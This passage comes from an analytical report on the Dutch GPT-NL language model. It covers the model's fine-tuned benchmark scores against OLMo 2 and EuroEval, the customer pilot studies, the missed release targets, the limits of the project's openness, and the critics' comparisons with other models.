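Customers use a fine-tuned model, so the scores after fine-tuning matter more than those of the pre-trained model. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues publish these scores only as charts with a written description, again for the epoch 2 version. They compared GPT-NL with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a newer generation of the American model whose training code they had built on. They fine-tuned both models on their own collection of examples and on Tülu 3, the open collection that OLMo's developers use.

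The first comparison used an internal test of about 5,000 requests. Qwen 3, a Chinese language model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and summaries on faithfulness, completeness and brevity. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 did better than GPT-NL on every type of task. The team attributes this to OLMo 2's training text, which had about six times as many tokens. After both models were fine-tuned on the team's own examples, OLMo 2 was only marginally ahead. Versions of GPT-NL fine-tuned only on Tülu 3 or only on summarising examples did worse than the version fine-tuned on all the data.

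The team infers from this that good fine-tuning examples matter more for these tasks than the scale of pre-training. But the test is biased towards that conclusion because its requests come from the same sources as the team's fine-tuning examples. A model that has learned how those sources phrase answers has an advantage that would not carry over to other requests.

EuroEval, whose questions come from other sources, gave what de Oliveira Filho and colleagues call a "markedly different picture". The fine-tuned GPT-NL models underperformed on many tasks, especially reasoning and knowledge, and versions that did well on the internal test often did worse on EuroEval. The fine-tuning examples included many multiple-choice questions, which is further evidence against blaming the answer format, though nearly all of those questions were in English.

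As a control, the team fine-tuned OLMo 2 on Tülu 3, which should have roughly reproduced the results of OLMo's developers but did not. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues suspect differences in settings, random starting values or equipment. Until someone finds the cause, the narrow gap between OLMo 2 and GPT-NL is weak evidence, because the team's set-up may have held OLMo 2 back.

Three months later, TNO stated in slides that early training results showed GPT-NL outperforming comparable models such as OLMo 2 on tasks like summarising. The slides do not give scores, the size of the OLMo 2 model or the language of the test. The claim could be true of the smaller OLMo 2 models, or of summaries in Dutch, since OLMo 2 was trained mainly on English. It doesn't fit the comparison with the 32-billion-parameter version, in which the untuned OLMo 2 did better than GPT-NL on every task, including summarising.

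None of these scores is for a fine-tuned version of the final model. The project has a separate evaluation team and a group that tests the model's safety by attacking it, but no evaluation report from either has been found. The comparison models are also ageing. By December 2026, Llama 3.1 was more than two years old and OLMo 2 32B was more than a year and a half old.

### The pilots

Lensink responds to unfavourable comparisons by saying that GPT-NL does not have to match the world's best models straight away, as long as it adds value in practice. IO+ summed up her talk in April 2026 with the phrase "good enough". Whether GPT-NL is good enough depends on the task, and the pilots with the launching customers should show this better than general benchmarks.

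Computer Weekly reports that in each pilot a TNO team installs the model on the customer's own machines, tests it for three to six months and then adapts it to particular uses. The customers pay for the research. The first five studies began in February 2026. The Interior Ministry pays for three of them, and the other two belong to TNO and the NFI, so none came from the open market. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes the ministry's role as linking its projects with TNO to test and further develop the model.

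TNO's progress report gives the designs. The ministry's three studies match GPT-NL's intended tasks closely:

- **Gem** is a chatbot that almost thirty municipalities use and that held nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. GPT-NL answers residents' questions, and the researchers judge the quality of its answers on topics that matter to municipalities.
- **HIP** helps civil servants write letters about matters such as debts and benefits in plain language. The researchers compare GPT-NL with the best model now in use for HIP.
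- **The Overheid.nl assistant** answers questions from information on the government's website. The researchers compare GPT-NL's answers with those of the current commercial model.

HIP may be the hardest of the three for GPT-NL because it depends on simplification, for which the team had poor fine-tuning examples and no benchmark. The Overheid.nl study most directly tests answering from documents, where the RULER scores were weak. Both have a clear standard of comparison, so they are more useful than a demonstration. The description of Gem mentions no rival model, although Computer Weekly reports a comparison with the models that municipalities use now.

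The NFI's forensic study also has a clear point of comparison, the institute's current models for classifying evidence. Success would show that GPT-NL is a good basis for a specialised classifier, but not that it can write a reliable summary. TNO's own study concerns confidential documents that staff may not put into Microsoft's Copilot, TNO's default AI tool. When the study began, TNO had not decided exactly how it would use GPT-NL.

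No results from these five studies had surfaced by early December 2026, although even a six-month test that began in February would have ended in August. The HSD Foundation headline *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026) appeared in March, only weeks after the studies began, so it could not have been based on a finished trial.

Two more organisations joined later. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the KB, the national library, began a study with the GPT-NL team in June. The study partly aims to find out what the library could use the model for, so it is at an earlier stage than a comparison of answers. It has no known findings yet.

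The newspaper publisher DPG Media is testing GPT-NL in its newsroom. TNO announced in November 2026 that the test would examine whether a Dutch model can support journalists without compromising their tone of voice, standards or editorial independence. Tone is hard to get right for a model that has had no preference tuning. No scores or editors' verdicts from the test are known.

Both newcomers have a stake in the outcome. The KB supplied text for the training data and has a seat on the Content Board. DPG Media owns NU.nl, one of the news sites in the licensing agreement, so it would share in any licence revenue. Favourable findings would be more convincing from a customer with nothing to gain from GPT-NL's success, though this is no reason to distrust the newcomers' findings in advance.

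## When was GPT-NL due, and what has been released?

By early December 2026, TNO had not announced a general release of GPT-NL. The organisations in the pilots have the beta version. Everyone else can download the code and the public part of the training text, but not the model. In the progress report of 26 February, TNO promised the wider release for the second half of 2026, so it has until 31 December to meet that deadline. Brinkkemper said in the same report that the release would come in the autumn.

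### Targets and outcomes

At the launch on 2 November 2023, TNO gave no date for a finished model. It described a first year for developing the model and a second phase for using it, with computing power from Snellius. In her 2024 slides, Lensink scheduled data collection and preparation until September 2024, then training and fine-tuning from October 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In January 2025, before training had begun, IO+ still expected organisations to use the model before the end of that year (*GPT-NL in the making*, 2025).

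| Announced | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Lensink | Data ready by September 2024 | Still growing after June 2025 |
| 2024, Lensink | Training starts in October 2024 | Started on 16 June 2025, about eight months late |
| 2024, Lensink | Training and fine-tuning done by mid-2025 | Both ran until December 2025, about six months late |
| January 2025, IO+ | Model in use during 2025 | First pilots in February 2026 |
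| July 2025, TNO | Model improved and prepared for first use in the last quarter of 2025 | Broadly met |
| July 2025, Vels | Intensive training until the end of October 2025 | Ended in December, at least six weeks late |
| July 2025, Vels | First outside tests in early 2026 | Met in February 2026 |
| February 2026, TNO | Public dataset in the first quarter of 2026 | At least partly online by 11 April |
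| February 2026, TNO | Five launching customers, growing to ten | Seven known by early December |
| February 2026, TNO | Wider release in the second half of 2026 | None announced by early December |

Most of the delay arose before training began. Lensink's schedule allowed about eleven months for the data and nine for training and fine-tuning. The team spent more than nineteen months on the data before it could start training, and kept adding data afterwards. Pre-training then took six months.

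The forecasts of July 2025 were more accurate. TNO planned to improve the model and prepare it for first use in the last quarter of the year, and the team was fine-tuning it then. Vels, after interviewing Smit, reported that intensive training would last until the end of October. That date fits the three main epochs, which started on 16 June and would have ended around 31 October at TNO's figure of about a month and a half each. Annealing needed roughly two more weeks at the same speed. That leaves about a month unexplained, and interruptions on the shared machine probably account for much of it.

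It isn't clear whether the public dataset was late. TNO wanted to put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, by the end of March. IO+ reported on 11 April that the team had published parts of it, and van Oort and colleagues described the whole corpus in a paper that month. If the team missed the date, it was probably by a few weeks.

The shortfall is clearer in the number of launching customers. Computer Weekly expected ten by the spring of 2026, although TNO's progress report gives no month. The seven known participants are the first five, the KB and DPG Media, though others may have preferred to stay anonymous. Brinkkemper had said the first ten would include large financial institutions, but none of the seven is a bank or insurer.

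TNO did not announce a wider release on its project page in late November 2026. The page linked to the DPG Media trial of 10 November, which TNO presented as a test and not as the first sale of a finished product. In September, TNO had told Privacy First, a Dutch privacy foundation, that the focus was now on working with companies, governments and other partners, but it gave no release date.

### Why did the dates move?

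In its second progress report, TNO does not mention the October 2024 target or give a reason for missing it, but it does describe what made the work difficult. The team had no existing method for collecting text from commercial publishers and public bodies together, and it spent a lot of time in joint sessions explaining to libraries, universities and media companies what would happen to their data. The Content Board needed its own rules before anyone could join. The news publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model, and those talks led to the extra protection against extraction.

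Legal work also took time. Lensink says the rules have since become clearer and that the team, helped by good lawyers, has found a way of working that "brings calm". The team told Privacy First that it regularly came across privacy guidelines that were hard to apply to this kind of project. Lensink named the project's complexity, the small team and the limited budget as the biggest challenges of 2025.

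None of these statements links a specific obstacle to a specific missed date. The shortage of Dutch text is the most likely cause of the late start, because the team collected far less than it had planned. Lensink's slides set a goal of at least 500 billion Dutch tokens. In September 2024, when the team should have been finishing its collection, its slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL Data Expo 2024* (2024) gave a goal of at least 300 billion tokens, without a figure for Dutch. The team had 21 billion Dutch tokens when training began and 61 billion in the end, about an eighth of the original 500 billion.

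Brinkkemper says in the progress report that the team collected much more data than it had expected at the start. The total of 549 billion unique tokens is well above the September 2024 goal, but the team collected less Dutch data than expected.

Permission to use some Dutch text came too late for this model or has not come at all. On 16 December 2025, when pre-training had just ended or was about to, the copyright working group of the Dutch university libraries was still drafting conditions for training language models on theses, dissertations and articles that are not open access. According to UKB (2025), the libraries' joint body, members had asked what the conditions would be. Any agreement could only help a later version of GPT-NL.

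De Oliveira Filho and colleagues say that maintenance and shared use of Snellius lengthened the training run. Smit told Vels that something occasionally went wrong and the team had to reset the system. In the progress report, Lensink praises colleagues for a "babysitting" rota that continued through the summer. These problems can explain weeks of delay in late 2025, but not the eight months before the run began.

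The budget may have slowed the whole project by keeping the team small. With more money, the team would still have had to persuade publishers, and nobody in the project has said that a larger budget would have brought the start forward.

### What is open, and what is not?

| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Source code | Open source |
| Public corpus | Free to download |
| Licensed text | Closed; TNO promised only a description |
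| Technical documents and privacy assessment | Published |
| Weights | Controlled licence; so far only for pilots |

This is less than TNO suggested at the launch, when it called GPT-NL an open language model. "The source data and the algorithm will be completely public," Smit told the broadcaster RTL Z, as quoted by Computer Weekly. Computable reported that everyone would be able to see how the software worked and how the AI reached its conclusions. Lensink was more careful in her 2024 slides, where she promised to publish all the code and "cards" describing the datasets and models, but not all the data.

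The team could no longer keep Smit's promise once it licensed text from publishers. About 25 billion of the 61 billion Dutch tokens are now closed. TNO could have kept all its data public by leaving out the newspapers, but it would have lost much of its best Dutch text.

In a report on language models for the Dutch government, TNO (2026) calls openness a spectrum and reserves "fully open" for models whose training data, code and weights are all available. GPT-NL does not qualify because its weights and part of its training data are not openly available. Mistral 7B is nearly the opposite, with open weights and undisclosed training data.

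TNO keeps the weights closed for financial reasons as well as to know who uses the model. Computer Weekly reports that the subsidy's conditions require TNO to recover its running costs from users. It also reports that the weights are available "on request", but this seems to describe the planned licence more than the present situation, because in February TNO told both organisations and researchers to wait for the wider release. Launching customers already pay for staff hours and a licence, and can choose to pay a community fee. TNO had not set a price for anyone else when Computer Weekly asked about the plans.

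A researcher who wants to check the published test scores therefore cannot simply download the model and rerun the tests. Someone with a supercomputer could in principle use the code and the public corpus to train a similar model, but its training data would lack the newspapers.

### The hosted version and the successor

Each customer currently needs a private cloud or its own machines with GPUs that can run the 26-billion-parameter model. This suits the NFI, which cannot send evidence to an outside service, but is difficult for a small municipality. TNO is therefore working on a hosted version, which would run on a provider's computers and be available to customers over the internet. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advises the project, hopes for a Dutch or European provider, so that the money stays in Europe and the service does not depend on an American cloud. TNO has not named a provider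 or a date. IO+ reported in April that the hosted version would follow the general release.

The plans for a successor are vaguer. Lensink says the team is exploring whether it can build a more powerful model with more languages and functions. TNO's slides of March 2026 call the next stage "GPT-EU 2+", which suggests a European project, and the progress report mentions a GPT-NL 2.0. In the short term, the team wanted to improve how the model works with retrieved documents and add support for speech. It had put off actively collecting data for version 2.0 so it could concentrate on the pilots and the release.

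No budget for the successor is publicly known. The 13.5 million euros paid for the first version, and only a few customers pay fees for the pilots. Digital Government notes that the Dutch digitalisation strategy lists GPT-NL under its AI priority, which shows political support but doesn't commit any money. Half of the net licence revenue will go to the providers of licensed text, so the first model would need substantial sales to pay for a second.

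Moerel says in the progress report that the Netherlands is good at experimenting but reluctant to invest afterwards, and that starting capital is easier to find than money for the next step. She also advises against trying to solve ten separate uses at once and prefers to scale up in a more focused way. That advice fits poorly with a programme built around ten launching customers, each with its own use.

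### "Ready for use"

CIO Platform Nederland's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), published on the day of the progress report, summarises an article from the technology site Tweakers. The article reported that GPT-NL was ready and quoted a description of it as "the only language model that complies with the GDPR", the European privacy law. The summary names universities, researchers and public authorities as the intended users.

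Few of them could use it. Five feasibility studies were starting with a beta version, and TNO was telling researchers that same day to wait until the second half of the year. In June, CENL still described GPT-NL as a model "currently being developed". It would have been accurate to call the model "ready for testing". TNO encouraged the stronger reading by offering the model on its Ventures page as "ready to be deployed", though the same page invites launching customers to test and refine it.

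There is more evidence for the privacy claim. In January 2026 GPT-NL won a Dutch Privacy Award from Privacy First, which called it the world's first large language model that demonstrably complies with the GDPR. TNO has published its data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the privacy risks. The team says that the Dutch privacy regulator has used GPT-NL as an example in discussions of what the law allows, and that its French counterpart, CNIL, adapted its guidance in response to the project's experience.

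Neither a regulator's interest nor a foundation's prize establishes that GPT-NL complies with the law. The public evidence on the removal of personal data is also thin, since it rests on a manual check of 100 documents. Calling GPT-NL the "only" compliant model is harder to defend than calling it the "first", because it requires showing that every other model breaks the law. Smit came close to calling it the only one in his interview with Vels. He said that if the authorities enforced the rules, GPT-NL would be "pretty much the only party allowed on the Dutch market", but no court or regulator has confirmed that.

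Foreign coverage in 2026 focused on the publishers and the small budget. TechRadar's *The Netherlands' ambitious homegrown AI model enters the real world* said that the way the team trained GPT-NL may be the most striking thing about it. Computer Weekly was more reserved, noting that the first customers were close to the project and asking whether organisations would choose the model for its performance and not only on principle.

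### The sceptics

Within a month of the project's launch, Stoop (2023) asked in *A Dutch GPT*, a column for a University of Amsterdam magazine, whether its goals were achievable. According to Computer Weekly, competing with the leading models, or even complementing them, would take continued investment that 13.5 million euros cannot cover. The team hardly disputes this, saying it never meant to compete on scale.

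The argument over GPT-NL's quality became public in June 2026, when the Dutch were debating their dependence on leading American models after one of them, Anthropic's Fable, abruptly became unavailable. Some commentators used the debate to attack GPT-NL, mostly without having seen it. Rijgersberg, the former NFI project leader, had better evidence from the EuroEval scores in TNO's technical documentation, which he compared with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2, a newer European model. According to Keller on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, at least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of the four Dutch measures, which were grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and summarising.

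Keller added the Swiss model Apertus to the comparison. Its version with 8 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-NL's size, did better on all four measures. On knowledge it scored 41, about the same as GPT-3.5, while GPT-NL scored 2, far below the level Smit was aiming for. Keller also places GPT-NL's summarising score at the bottom of the scale, so the 61 that the team called acceptable looks poor.

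He blames the team's strict choice of data but concedes that the comparison cannot prove this, because Apertus also had more training text and differs in other ways. He is too generous in treating the scores as provisional because instruction fine-tuning was still to come. The team had already fine-tuned a version in 2025 and found that it, too, underperformed on many EuroEval tasks.

TNO's replies concern the model's purpose more than its scores. Smit had argued in 2025 that large organisations could fine-tune GPT-NL for their own tasks and eventually get the same performance. In April 2026 Lensink told developers that the model did well at summarising, and at answering from documents when it had enough context, but that simplification needed more work and the model could perform poorly without clear input. These are reasonable descriptions of a specialised tool, but they do not answer Rijgersberg's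 comparison. The team itself chose GPT-3.5 as its yardstick and summarising as one of its three tasks, so good results from the pilots would be a better reply.

Keller also objects to the secrecy. He wrote that in June the model was not public and nobody with access had described its performance on the record. The team considers itself unusually open. It told Privacy First that publishing the privacy assessment makes an organisation vulnerable, and that this is the reason to publish it. TNO has published far more about how it made GPT-NL than most companies do about their models, including the scores its critics use, but it has not let outsiders try the model.

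In the second part of his essay, Keller asks whether the rightholders will get paid. They share in the licence revenue, which can come only from the few organisations in the pilots until the wider release.
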